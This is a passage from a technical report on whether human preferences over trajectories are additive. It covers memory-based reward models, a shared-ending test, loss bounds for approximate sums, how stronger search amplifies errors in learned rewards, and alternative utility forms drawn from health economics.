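This issue often does not arise for ordinary chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this kind of training adjusts a language model at the level of the whole response. If a response counts as a single step, it has only one reward, so the comparisons contain no information about additivity or discounting.

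### Models with memory

A different line of research gives up the assumption that the reward depends only on the current step. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, let the reward depend on a hidden state h that the model updates at every step:

return = sum over steps of R(s, a, h)

The researchers tested this on five simulated tasks that require memory. In one, an agent is rewarded for being in a treasure zone only if it has already picked up a key, and the recorded state includes the agent's position but not whether it has the key. On this task, a model without memory predicted the total return of a trajectory with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.36 to 0.49 for three models with memory. On nearly every measure, the best design did better than the memoryless model trained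 on correct labels until at least 30% of its own training labels were swapped.

This shows that an algorithm can learn what to store in memory, at least when two numbers are enough, as they were here. It doesn't show how often people's preferences require memory, because a computer program produced all the labels, which were exact returns instead of comparisons between pairs.

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) used human comparisons, but the researchers made them themselves. In its model, each step's reward can depend on everything earlier in the segment. The model multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on the whole segment, including later steps, so a few critical moments can dominate. The researchers trained simulated robots on the learned rewards and compared the results with those from two simpler models. The table gives average scores (higher is better).

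| Tasks | No memory | Memory, equal weights | Memory and varying weights | The task's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Handling objects | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The gains on the first two groups of tasks are large, but they are weak evidence that the researchers' preferences weren't additive. The new model also did well when a program labeled the segments by adding up Markov rewards. Describing those labels doesn't require memory, so at least part of the model's advantage must come from something else, such as rewards that are easier to learn from. A model with memory but equal weights did worse than one without memory at handling objects and in both of the large mazes.

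The human labels often differed from the program's. In Kim and colleagues' example, the human considered the robot's direction and the program did not. This seems more like looking ahead than remembering, and a sum of per-step rewards plus an estimate of future value could represent it.

There is also a mismatch between the weighted sum of rewards that the model fits to people's comparisons and the plain sum that the robot maximizes. The weights help explain people's choices, but they depend on later steps, so a robot in the middle of a task can't know them. Kim and colleagues therefore train the robot on the rewards alone.

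The most convincing case for giving the reward memory is a one-legged robot that learned from 300 comparisons to do two backflips in each jump, which a robot trained on a Markov reward did not learn to do. Whether a second flip is wanted depends on how many the robot has already done, which can't be determined from its current position and speed. Adding a flip counter to the state would remove the need for any other memory.

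More recent methods mostly assume the form of preferences over time. *RLAF* (2025) replaces the person who compares segments with a small automaton that tracks progress through a task. The paper proves that the resulting policy is nearly optimal for a goal that depends on history, under assumptions that include consistent labels and enough exploration. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) learns from the moment at which a person steps in to correct a robot. It tries assuming either that the value of the robot's behavior fell steadily until then or that it rose to a peak and then dropped. The peak-end rule inspired the second assumption, but that rule describes how people judge an experience afterwards, not when they interrupt one. Since nobody observes the peak, the method has to estimate when it occurred, so a good fit would be only indirect evidence that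 it existed.

### A test with shared endings

Better predictions from a complicated model cannot show whether additivity failed or something else did. A more targeted test uses two beginnings, a and b, which have the same number of steps and finish in the same state, and two endings, c and d, which start from that state. People compare

- a then c with b then c
- a then d with b then d

If value is a sum, the shared ending cancels, and the log-odds of preferring a to b are the same in both comparisons. In general, the change in the log-odds is

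[U(a, c) − U(b, c)] − [U(a, d) − U(b, d)]

which is the cross-difference. The regret model also predicts no change, because the steps of the ending contribute the same regret to both options. So does bootstrapped return, because the two options finish in the same state. The test therefore separates a failure of additivity from the looking ahead that Knox and colleagues found.

In the task with the key, the agent picks up the key in beginning a but not in beginning b, and both beginnings finish at the same spot. The agent then goes to the treasure in ending c or walks away in ending d. If people choose a over b 80% of the time when the ending is c and 50% of the time when it is d, the log-odds of choosing a fall from 1.39 to 0. With 100 independent choices for each ending, the standard error of this change is about 0.32, so the change would be hard to dismiss as chance.

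The violation occurs here because the state doesn't record whether the agent has the key. If it did, a and b would finish in different states and a Markov reward could handle the task. A failed test therefore means that the reward must depend on something besides the recorded state, which need not be psychological.

None of the reward-learning studies above ran this test on people, but the museum visitors who chose dates for a French dinner answered a question of the same form. When both options also included a lobster dinner on the last Saturday, the group's log-odds of preferring the later French dinner fell from about 2 to about 0.

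### What the test assumes about noise

The interpretation of the log-odds depends on several assumptions about how people make mistakes.

*Equal noise for both endings.* The logistic formula measures differences in value relative to the noise in people's choices. If one ending is long or confusing, people may choose more randomly, which moves the log-odds toward zero even if value is a sum. But more noise cannot turn a majority for *a* into a majority for *b*. A reversal is therefore much stronger evidence that value is not a sum, because it only requires that a person choose the option they prefer more than half of the time. If the answers come from a group, researchers also need to check that individuals reverse, because differences in noise between people could shift the majority.

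When the log-odds shrink without reversing, the test cannot distinguish between two kinds of people. One multiplies the value of the beginning by the value of the ending, and so cares more about the beginning when the ending is good. The other adds the two values but chooses more carefully when the ending is good. To tell them apart, researchers would have to include gambles, such as the coin flips that test additive independence.

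An example by Knox and colleagues shows why comparisons between guaranteed outcomes are not enough without a model of noise in people's choices. An agent can play safe for 0 or take a bet with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The agent should bet if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a person who never makes mistakes prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so these choices don't reveal whether the agent should bet. If choices are noisy, people would choose a prize of 11 over playing safe slightly more often than they would a prize of 9, but any conclusion about whether to bet would then depend entirely on the noise having the assumed shape.

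Someone who remembers the first comparison may repeat their answer to be consistent, so researchers should put other questions between the comparisons. Ten answers from one person are also not independent, and researchers should not count them as if they came from ten people.

People may attend only to how the clips end and ignore whatever they share, as can happen with the options in direct tests of utility independence. They would then pass the test whatever their preferences. Showing the clips one after the other, without pointing out what they share, helps prevent this.

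People's estimates of future value should depend only on the last state they see, but a clumsy beginning may suggest that the agent will be clumsy later. The simplest remedy is to compare sequences of steps that end when the task is over.

Pooling answers from different people can hide a violation, as it did with Anna and Ben. It can't create one if the same people make the comparison with both endings and each of them is additive and equally noisy throughout, because each person's probability of choosing a would then be the same for both endings. Sample size is a more serious problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 in the log-odds, researchers need about 1,600 independent choices per ending, which in total is almost twice the size of the whole delivery dataset. A realistic study can therefore find strong interactions in a group but can't measure weak ones in each person.

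### Other signs of misfit

Developers who already have a dataset can look at the *residuals*, the differences between people's choices and the predicted probabilities. If the model is right, residuals should not depend on anything else about the segments. The table lists patterns that would indicate a problem.

| Residuals depend on | Likely explanation | Compatible with a sum? |
|---|---|---|
| How promising the last state is | People look ahead | Yes, with an estimate of future value |
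| How good the first state was | People judge the decisions, as in the regret model | Yes, a sum of regrets |
| Length | The constant in the reward is wrong, or people judge by the average | Only in the first case |
| The order of the same steps | Some periods count more, or steps affect one another | Only in the first case |
| The single best or worst step | Peaks dominate the judgment, or the reward function is too smooth | Only in the second case |
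| Whether two particular events both occur | The value of one depends on the other | Only if the state records the first event |

If every pair in the dataset contains two segments of equal length, the residuals can look perfect even when the constant added to each step's reward is completely wrong. Detecting this error requires comparisons between segments of different lengths, but people who ignore duration will answer those in a way that no sum of per-step rewards can match.

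If people's choices are circular, so that they reliably prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no single score per segment can describe them, whether or not the score is a sum of per-step rewards. Adding memory to the model would not help.

Showing people some pairs twice helps measure how much of the misfit is noise, which is worth knowing before blaming additivity. Careless answers don't explain the misfit in the delivery study well, though. When Knox and colleagues allowed for a fixed share of random answers, the losses of all their models stayed the same to three decimal places.

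A fair baseline for a model with memory is an equally large network that adds up per-step rewards, gives each position in the segment its own weight, and includes an estimate of future value. If the model with memory still predicts new choices better, that is evidence that people's preferences are not a sum over the recorded states. The evidence is stronger if the model also correctly predicts how preferences between two beginnings change depending on the ending that follows both.

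## How much an agent can lose by acting on an approximate sum

A sum can misdescribe someone's preferences and still lead to good decisions, because many errors don't change which option ranks highest. Deciding whether a plain sum is good enough therefore requires knowing how much worse off people could be if an agent maximized it. The uncited results below come from short derivations made for this report.

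### The loss is at most twice the largest error

Let U be a person's true utility and S the sum that the agent maximizes. Suppose S is within ε of U on every trajectory that can actually occur. Averaging can't make the error larger, so the expected S of any policy is also within ε of its expected U. Now compare the policy that is best for the person with the one the agent chooses:

U(best) ≤ S(best) + ε ≤ S(chosen) + ε ≤ U(chosen) + 2ε

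The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because the agent chose the policy with the highest S. So the agent loses at most 2ε. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) uses the same reasoning to show that an agent trained on a sufficiently accurate learned reward is close to optimal.

The limit applies even if the best policy for the person remembers the past and the agent's policy doesn't, because memory can't increase a sum of Markov rewards. If the agent's search falls short of the highest possible S, the shortfall adds to the 2ε.

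An agent that acts on an approximate sum can lose as much as 2ε, where ε is the sum's maximum error. For example, if two treatments are worth 9 and 8 but the sum gives 8.5 for both, ε is 0.5, and an agent that picks the worse treatment loses 1.

Often the loss is much smaller, because only differences between errors matter. Write e for the error S − U. Then

U(best) − U(chosen) = [S(best) − S(chosen)] + [e(chosen) − e(best)]

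The first bracket is never positive, so the loss is at most e(chosen) − e(best). If S is 100 too high for every trajectory, the loss is zero. The example of the delivery van that earns money with every move shows that a constant error in each *step* is harmless only if all trajectories have the same length.

Suppose S ranks option A above option B by a margin m. The person prefers B only if S overvalues A relative to B by more than m. The loss from choosing A is then the amount by which this relative overvaluation exceeds m.

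### A treatment choice

In Richardson, Hall and Salkeld's breast cancer study, the sum was 30% to 50% higher than the value the women gave the whole profile. Suppose treatment A leads to a decline like the one in the study and has a sum of 10 QALYs, while treatment B leads to steady health and has an accurate sum of 8. If the sum for A is 30% too high, A is worth 10 / 1.3 = 7.7 QALYs, and if it is 50% too high, 10 / 1.5 = 6.7. An agent that maximizes the sum chooses A, and the patient loses between 0.3 and 1.3 QALYs compared with B.

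The sum ranks A above B by 2 QALYs but overvalues A by 2.3 to 3.3 QALYs, so correcting the error reverses the choice. If B were worth 7 QALYs, overvaluing A by 30% would not change the choice. The choice would also stay the same if both treatments led to a similar decline and the sum overvalued both by 30%, because dividing both values by 1.3 preserves their ranking. The risk of choosing the wrong treatment is greatest when an agent compares trajectories of different shapes.

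The direct values in that study may be inaccurate, and the researchers had to assume a discount rate. A is the wrong choice only if the sum overvalues it by more than 25%. If half of the measured excess came from the study's method, the true overvaluation would be 15% to 25%, and A would be worth 8.0 to 8.7, so choosing it would do no harm. A measured overvaluation of 30% to 50% is therefore a good reason to check a choice with a margin of 2 QALYs, but it isn't enough to show that the choice is wrong.

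### What a cross-difference costs

The cross-difference of a person's preferences limits how well any sum can fit them. Let D be the cross-difference of U over the four trajectories that combine a or b in the first period with c or d in the second. Any sum has a cross-difference of zero, so D equals the cross-difference of the four errors. If no error is larger than ε in size, |D| is at most 4ε. The largest error is therefore at least |D|/4.

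Some sum attains this limit. Lowering the values of (a, c) and (b, d) by D/4 and raising those of (a, d) and (b, c) by D/4 reduces the cross-difference from D to zero, so the new values are a sum.

Ismailov (2007), in *On the theorem of M. Golomb*, credits the general result behind this to a 1951 paper by Diliberto and Straus on approximating a function of two variables by a sum of two functions of one variable. The result uses closed loops of points in which each move changes only one variable, alternately the first and the second. A loop's score is the sum of the function's values around it, taken with alternating signs and divided by the number of points. The largest score over all loops is the error of the best sum. For a loop of four points, the score is D/4.

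With more than two states per period, longer loops can force a larger error. The alternating total around a loop of 2k trajectories splits into k − 1 cross-differences, so if D is now the largest cross-difference anywhere, the loop forces an error of at most (k − 1)D/(2k), which is less than D/2. When any state can follow any other, the largest error of the best sum therefore lies between D/4 and D/2, and an agent that maximizes this sum loses at most D. Researchers who could measure D would know this error to within a factor of two.

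Echenique (2025) proves related results in decision theory, showing that behavior that almost satisfies an axiom implies a utility function close to the standard form, both for risky choices and for choices over time.

For the person who multiplies health states worth 1 and 0.551, the cross-difference is 0.202. The best sum therefore misses by about 0.050 on all four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Product | Best-fitting sum | Error |
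|---|---|---|---|
| Good, good | 1.000 | 0.950 | −0.050 |
| Good, bad | 0.551 | 0.601 | +0.050 |
| Bad, good | 0.551 | 0.601 | +0.050 |
| Bad, bad | 0.304 | 0.253 | −0.050 |

The errors are equal in size and alternate in sign around the loop. *A note on the approximation by a sum of two algebras* (2024) describes a general test of this kind for a best fit, similar to Chebyshev's classical test for polynomials.

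If all outcomes are certain, the agent loses nothing from these errors, because the sum ranks the four trajectories correctly. But the sum assigns the same value, 0.601, to a coin flip between two good periods and two bad ones as it does to one good period for certain. To the person, the coin flip is worth 0.652 and the certain good period is worth 0.551. If the coin flip is made even slightly worse, the agent chooses the certain good period and loses almost 0.101. This is twice the error of 0.050, which is the largest loss the general bound allows.

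With other preferences, an agent can lose value even when there are no gambles. The designer who wants a robot to press different colors in two rooms might value success at 1 and failure at 0. The cross-difference then has size 2, and the best sum gives every combination 0.5. An agent that maximizes this sum has no reason to avoid pressing the same color twice, which loses the full value of 1.

### How the loss grows with the horizon

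Errors can add up over a long trajectory. In the simplest case, a person's utility is a sum of rewards, but the agent knows each reward only to within δ. Over T steps, its estimate of the total can be off by Tδ, so it loses at most 2Tδ by acting on that estimate. For example, Attema and Brouwer's average weights for back pain all lie within 0.045 of the middle of their range.

If the sum leaves out interactions between steps, the loss depends on how many steps interact. Suppose the error from ignoring the interaction between two steps varies by at most κ across trajectories.

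- If only adjacent steps interact, there are T − 1 such pairs, and the loss is at most κ(T − 1). A bonus for each improvement in health over the previous year is an example.
- If every step interacts with every other, there are T(T − 1)/2 pairs, and the loss is at most κT(T − 1)/2.

The table uses δ = 0.05 and κ = 0.1. The last column gives the actual maximum loss for the person who multiplies states worth 1 and 0.551, if the agent acts on the best-fitting sum.

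| Steps | Errors in each reward, 2Tδ | Adjacent steps interact | All pairs interact | Product of health states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 43.5 | 0.78 |

If each step is worth up to 1, the limits in the second and third columns stay at about a tenth of the total value, however long the trajectory is. The limit for all pairs grows faster than the total value and eventually exceeds it. The limit then no longer rules out losing everything, although the real loss may be far smaller.

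The product shows both effects. Its utility always lies between 0 and 1, so the loss can't exceed 1, but it comes close. Over ten periods, compare two options:

- a 70% chance of ten good periods and a 30% chance of ten bad ones
- exactly three bad periods for certain, at random times

Each period has a 30% chance of being bad under both options, so any sum of per-period rewards gives them equal value. But the person values the first option at 0.70 and the second at 0.17. A sum that is nearly accurate over two periods can therefore be a poor approximation over a whole life.

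For three periods, the exact limit also follows from Ismailov's work. Golomb extended the two-variable formula to any number of variables, and Ismailov closed a gap that other mathematicians had found in the proof. One of Ismailov's examples, a set of five points in three dimensions, can be read as a comparison of two health gambles. The first gives a two-in-three chance of good health throughout and a one-in-three chance of bad health throughout. The second gives a single bad period at a random time. Under the product, the values of the two gambles differ by 0.17, so every sum is off by at least half of that, 0.086, on some trajectory.

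In Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's model, a multiplier on one step scales the value of everything after it, so ignoring one can cause a large error. If an agent ignores a multiplier of 0.9 on the first step, it overvalues the remaining steps by a tenth of their total value before the multiplier is applied. This error can be larger when more steps remain.

A wrong discount factor has a similar effect. Suppose a person counts all years equally, each year is worth between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts by a factor of 0.97. The agent then undervalues year t by up to 1 − 0.97^(t−1). In total, it can lose at most 1.2 over ten years and 10.0 over thirty, which is 12% and 33% of the most that could be gained. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, prove a bound of this type for language models trained with more weight on the early parts of a response. Their bound also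 grows with sequence length.

### Why a small average error is weak assurance

All of these limits depend on the largest error, which developers almost never know. They usually know the average error on trajectories similar to the training data, but an agent may follow trajectories unlike those.

Suppose an agent chooses among 4 actions at each of 10 steps, and the training data come from uniformly random behavior. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible paths, all equally likely. If the fitted sum is exactly right except for one path that it overvalues by 10, its average error is about 0.00001, and a sample of 10,000 paths has less than a 1% chance of including the overvalued path. But if that path's inflated value is higher than the value of every other path, an agent that maximizes the sum will always take it.

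In general, the average error under the agent's behavior can be as much as C times the average error in the data, where C is the largest ratio between how often the agent produces a trajectory and how often the data contain it. In this example, C is 1,048,576. The similar ratio for single steps is only 4, because the agent always takes a given action at a given step and the random data contain that action a quarter of the time. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves that the ratio for whole trajectories can be as large as the per-step ratio raised to the power of the number of steps, as it is here.

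If value really is a sum, the example has only 40 rewards to learn, one for each action at each step, and each appears in a quarter of the data. Even then, the per-step ratio is not always enough. Zhan and colleagues prove that, for some datasets, no method can guarantee a loss that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on this result when it calls learning from a fixed set of comparisons strictly harder than learning from observed rewards.

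Jia and colleagues prove a more optimistic result, that per-step coverage is enough if the true reward is a sum and the data come from a policy that depends only on the current state. The error in a policy's estimated value then shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories, and it grows with the horizon to the power of 1.5 rather than exponentially.

The source of the data helps to reconcile the two results. Suppose the data contain only "a, then d" and "b, then c". Each action is well represented, but comparisons reveal only the total for each pair of actions. They can't show whether "a, then c" would be very good or very bad, because an equally large penalty for d could cancel a large reward for a. If a and b lead to the same state, a policy that looks only at that state would sometimes follow a with c, and comparisons would then reveal the total for that pair too.

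Jia and colleagues' result is a strong practical argument for sums because it greatly reduces the amount of data needed. But it assumes additivity, so it can't justify that assumption. If a person's utility contains interactions, the data have to cover the combinations that interact. Their version for human comparisons also needs exponentially more data as the range of returns grows, because nearly everyone chooses an option that is clearly better, and it's then hard to tell from the choices how much better it is.

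*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) gives an example of a misleading average in a simulated maze. It measures how far several reward functions are from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and what happens when an agent trains on them. The table compares the true reward, one learned from simulated comparisons, and one called Mirage.

| Reward function | Distance from the truth, random behavior | Distance, random and expert behavior mixed | True return of the trained agent |
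|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

When tested on random behavior, the Mirage reward looks four times as accurate as the learned reward, yet the agent trained on it does far worse. Adding expert behavior to the test data reveals the problem. The distance measure used in these tests ignores harmless differences such as a change of scale, so they can't explain the result. *STARC* (2023) shows that this measure does not limit worst-case losses in general and proposes other measures with stronger guarantees.

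A learned reward can also work for the agent trained alongside it but fail for a new one. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, points out that researchers mostly judge a learned reward by the first agent, and demonstrates failures when the same reward is used to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent probably explores trajectories that the first one never produced, where nobody had corrected the reward.

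### How search finds the errors

An agent looks for the trajectory with the highest S, which may be high because the trajectory is good or because the sum overestimates its value. Suppose many trajectories are equally good, and the sum's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 10 trajectories is overvalued by 1.5 on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by 3.2. Searching more trajectories therefore increases the average error of the chosen one, even though the sum itself hasn't changed.

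Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured this effect in simulated robots. They fitted per-step rewards to comparisons with the usual logistic formula. At each step, the robot generated 256 plans of 20 steps each by adding noise to a plan from a policy that imitated earlier behavior. It added up the learned rewards for each plan, averaged the plans with more weight on those that scored well, and carried out the first action of the average. A gentle search weighted the plans almost equally, while a hard search gave almost all the weight to the best-scoring plans. The planner used the true simulator, so its predictions of each plan's outcome were exact.

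The table gives the average true return. The last two columns show what happened with the true reward and without any search.

| Task and source of the comparisons | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, true reward | Imitation policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner, crowd workers | 480 | 262 | 980 | 412 |
| One-legged hopper, crowd workers | 468 | 356 | 396 | 502 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 by a program | 707 | 504 | 1,090 | 898 |
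| Opening a drawer, 300 by a person | 851 | 216 | 1,090 | 898 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 by a program | 950 | 436 | 1,139 | 1,111 |

In every row, harder search lowered the true return. With the person's comparisons, harder search opened the drawer in none of 20 runs, whereas the imitation policy opened it in all 10. The hopper is a less clear case, because harder search also hurt when the planner used the true reward. This happened because the robot often fell over after the 20 steps that the planner planned ahead.

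The usual check, accuracy on new comparisons, did not reveal the problem. The reward fitted to the person's comparisons predicted 97% of new ones correctly, the highest accuracy of any. The reward fitted to 500 comparisons made by a program predicted 88% correctly, but its scores for the planner's own plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the plans' true returns. Many of those plans were close in value, and the person could not decide which was better in 55 of the 300 pairs. When the researchers ordered all 300 pairs correctly, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It never did when they used only the other 245, also ordered correctly.

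Bakshi and Bose also prove that if the errors have a standard deviation of σ across N equally likely plans, picking the plan that looks best can overstate the gain over an average plan by up to σ × √(N − 1). That limit is about 16σ for 256 plans and about 1,024σ for all 1,048,576 paths in the earlier example, where a standard deviation of just 0.01 allows an error of about 10. No smaller limit is possible without knowing more about the errors.

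This is a worst case, and search often helps. In a window-opening task, hard search raised the robot's return from 295 to between 375 and 392. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* finds that in many environments, optimizing an imperfect reward helps up to a critical point and then does harm. It also derives a rule for stopping early enough to avoid the harm.

An error may also never matter because the agent doesn't find it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient training, which gradually makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. It proves, in a simplified model, that a wrong reward for an output has a negligible effect over a given amount of training if the output is unlikely enough at the start. Some errors speed up learning. A mediocre output that is common at the start can hold the agent back for a long time, so giving it too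 low a reward can help the agent move on to better ones. The 2ε limit still applies to an agent that finishes its search, but a developer can't use it to predict which errors will matter during training.

Bakshi and Bose's experiments are not evidence about additivity, because the true objective in each task was itself a sum of per-step rewards. The errors came from limited or imperfect comparisons, and more comparisons sometimes removed them. When a program made 2,000 comparisons instead of 500, hard search became safe in the drawer task but not in the plate task. Collecting half of the 500 drawer comparisons on the planner's own trajectories also raised the return under hard search from 504 to 834.

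If a person's preferences contain interactions, more comparisons can't bring the largest error of a sum below D/4. Comparing the planner's own trajectories may still help by making the sum more accurate for the trajectories the agent currently takes. But the fitted rewards depend on which combinations the data contain, so improving the fit for those trajectories can worsen it for others, which the planner's next search may then choose.

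## Alternatives to a plain sum and what they cost

When the interactions in someone's preferences are too large to ignore, the sum has to be replaced with a different formula, because collecting more data won't fix it. The alternatives differ in how many values researchers must measure and how much of the past a planner must keep track of. To compare them, take a life of 10 periods with 5 possible states of health in each. A sum with a single reward function needs 5 values, plus a discount factor if later periods count less.

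### Different weights for different periods

The smallest change is to let each period have its own weight:

U = w₁v(x₁) + w₂v(x₂) + … + w₁₀v(x₁₀)

A sum with a separate weight for each period can represent the preferences of people who give later health more weight or treat the present as special. With 5 health states and 10 periods, it needs 14 values, 5 for the states and 9 for the weights, since we can set the first weight to 1. We can get the weights from people's answers to Attema and Brouwer's questions about the timing of back pain.

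If someone minds infertility at 30 but not at 80, weighting the periods differently isn't enough. Each period needs its own reward function, which raises the number of values to 50. Bleichrodt and Filko think this version captures the essential idea of QALYs and that constant discounting is an extra restriction.

Planning stays almost as easy as before. A planner that works backwards from the last period uses a different reward in each period, so the best treatment may depend on the patient's age as well as their health. This works only if the weights are tied to fixed dates or ages and aren't reset as time passes.

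### A curved value of time

The cautious person from earlier, whose utility for T healthy years is √T, is not risk neutral. When health varies, there are two ways to extend this curve:

- *By date*: year t has a weight of √t − √(t − 1), so utility is still a weighted sum.
- *By total*: we add up the QALYs first and then take the square root.

The square-root curve gives √T for T years in full health whether it applies to dates or to the total. Suppose someone spends 16 years in a state worth 0, then 9 years in full health. If the curve applies to dates, this life is worth √25 − √16 = 1, the same as one healthy year. If it applies to the total, the life is worth √9 = 3, the same as nine healthy years. An interviewer could find out which version fits a person by offering four healthy years instead, which are worth √4 = 2 under both versions. The person would prefer the offer only if the curve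 applies to dates.

For each version, the only extra data researchers need is the curve, which takes just one more number if they assume it is a power of T. Only the version that applies the curve to the total allows for interactions between periods. For example, suppose a person values a total at its square root, and a good period is worth 1 and a bad one 0. The cross-difference is √2 + √0 − √1 − √1 ≈ −0.59, which is negative, so this person is correlation averse.

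The drawback is that the planner has to remember the total so far, because that total affects which gambles the person will accept. Planning methods for people who are not risk neutral already do this. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* mentions one by Bäuerle and Ott that adds the cumulative reward to the state. If the 5 states are worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, there are only 37 possible totals when the last period begins. With less regular values there are many more, and the planner would have to group similar totals.

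### Adding memory to the state

Recording part of the past in the state, as with the total here, is called *state augmentation*. Early and colleagues point out that this memory can represent something in the outside world or something about the person, such as a mood left by earlier events.

In one of Early and colleagues' simulated tasks, the agent loses 1 point for each step it spends in a treasure zone during the first 50 steps and gains 1 point for each step it spends there afterwards, so the memory only has to count elapsed steps. In another, the treasure is worth more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone, so the memory has to record that time. Without access to this memory, the agent couldn't distinguish situations that call for different actions. Their learned reward model therefore passes its memory to the agent along with each reward.

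For health, it may be most useful to let the reward depend on how long a person has already been in their current state, because such a reward can represent a maximal endurable time. With five states and durations from 1 to 10 periods, this takes 50 values, which can be obtained by asking people about staying in one health state throughout.

The designer also has to decide what resets the count of years in pain. Suppose, as before, that the first five years in severe pain are worth 0.3 each and later years −0.2, and that a healthy year is worth 1. One healthy year followed by ten years in pain is worth 1 + 1.5 − 1 = 1.5. If the healthy year comes in the middle and resets the count, the same eleven years are worth 1.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 4. An agent would therefore place a high value on interrupting the pain. That is right if a break restores the person's endurance, but wrong if their endurance depends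 on the total time in pain. Questions about constant health can't settle this because they contain no breaks.

A reward that depends on both the current and previous states requires 30 values, 5 for the first period and 25 for the possible pairs of states after that. It can represent relief after pain, a bonus for improvement and any other effect between neighboring periods.

A reward that depends only on the current and previous Saturdays does not explain the choices of the museum visitors who moved their French dinner from the third Saturday to the first when the researchers added a lobster dinner on the fifth. They were at home on the fourth Saturday either way, so the fifth Saturday's reward is the same under both options and cancels. Explaining their choices requires a longer memory, such as the number of Saturdays since the last fancy dinner. Moving the French dinner means the lobster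 comes four Saturdays later instead of two, and people may enjoy it more after the longer gap.

### Peaks, endings and minimums

The peak-end rule looks very unlike a sum, but it becomes one if the state shows the highest discomfort so far and whether the current step is the last. At every step, charge the agent half of any increase in the peak. At the last step, also charge half of the current discomfort. For the ratings 2, 5, 8, 4 from Varey and Kahneman's study, the charges are:

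| Step | Discomfort | Peak so far | Charge for the peak | Charge for the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

The charges add up to 6, which is the average of the peak and the end. This works for any series, because the increases in the peak add up to the final peak.

If nobody knows in advance when the episode will end, we can instead subtract half of each rise in discomfort from the reward and add half of each fall, counting discomfort as 0 before the first step. The state then has to include the previous step's discomfort, but the total is right no matter when the episode ends. Neither method works with discounting, because the discounted changes no longer add up to the final discomfort.

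With 5 states of health, the planner has to distinguish at most 15 combinations of the current state and the worst one so far, so a peak-end goal is not hard to compute. The objection is that an agent with this goal would prolong a painful procedure to make it end more gently, a choice that Kahneman and colleagues called a mistake.

The same memory works for the *minimum*, which makes a trajectory only as good as its worst step. The agent's first reward is the value of the first step, and each later reward is the change in the running minimum, which is either zero or negative. For steps worth 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, the rewards are 0.8, 0 and −0.5, which add up to 0.3. A minimum suits goals such as never letting a patient's blood pressure leave a safe range. It is an implausible description of how people value whole lives. After one year worth 0.3, someone with such preferences would not care whether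 the remaining years were also worth 0.3 or were spent in full health.

Some models of human preferences use a minimum over possible outcomes instead of over time. Bleichrodt and Filko's general model allows for people who judge a gamble entirely by the worst life it could lead to. One example in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences* evaluates each step under the least favorable probabilities in a given set. In both cases, the value of each possible life can still be a sum.

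### Products and multipliers

A planner can also combine periods differently without remembering more. The general product from earlier adds one number, k, to the values of the states:

1 + kU = (1 + kv(x₁)) × (1 + kv(x₂)) × …

One question is enough to estimate k if the person follows expected utility theory and both periods count equally. The interviewer asks the person to choose between one good and one bad period for certain and a gamble that gives two good periods with probability p and two bad ones otherwise, varying p until the person is indifferent. If a good period is worth 1 and a bad one 0, then p × (2 + k) = 1, so k = 1/p − 2. If the person is indifferent at p = 0.5, k is 0 and a plain sum fits. Indifference at 0.4 gives k = 0.5, and indifference at 0.6 gives k = −0.33.

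Planning needs no memory as long as every factor is positive. The planner works backwards as usual but multiplies instead of adding. If k is negative, it minimizes the product, because U rises as the product falls.

Bleichrodt and Filko conclude that their students' individual answers were largely consistent with a multiplicative model. That seems to overstate the fit, since most of the students failed at least one test of utility independence.

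A single k also forces all interactions in the same direction, and if the same v applies to every period, the order of the periods makes no difference. The simpler formula multiplies the quality weights themselves, so two periods in a state worse than death, at −0.5 each, would give +0.25. Bleichrodt and Filko avoid this by assuming that every state is better than death. The simple product also shrinks as life gets longer, and at a quality of 0.9 it falls from 0.35 after ten periods to 0.12 after twenty. The version with k avoids both problems if every factor is positive, because a period of being dead contributes a factor of 1.

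Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's model is more flexible. It gives each state its own reward and multiplier, so 5 states require 10 values. *Time Preference and Individual Health Profiles* (Guerrero and Herrero, 1999) proposes a similar model for health, called *semi-separable*. The model assumes that nothing after death matters and that choices about the future do not depend on the past. It resembles discounted QALYs, except that the discount rate depends on past states of health.

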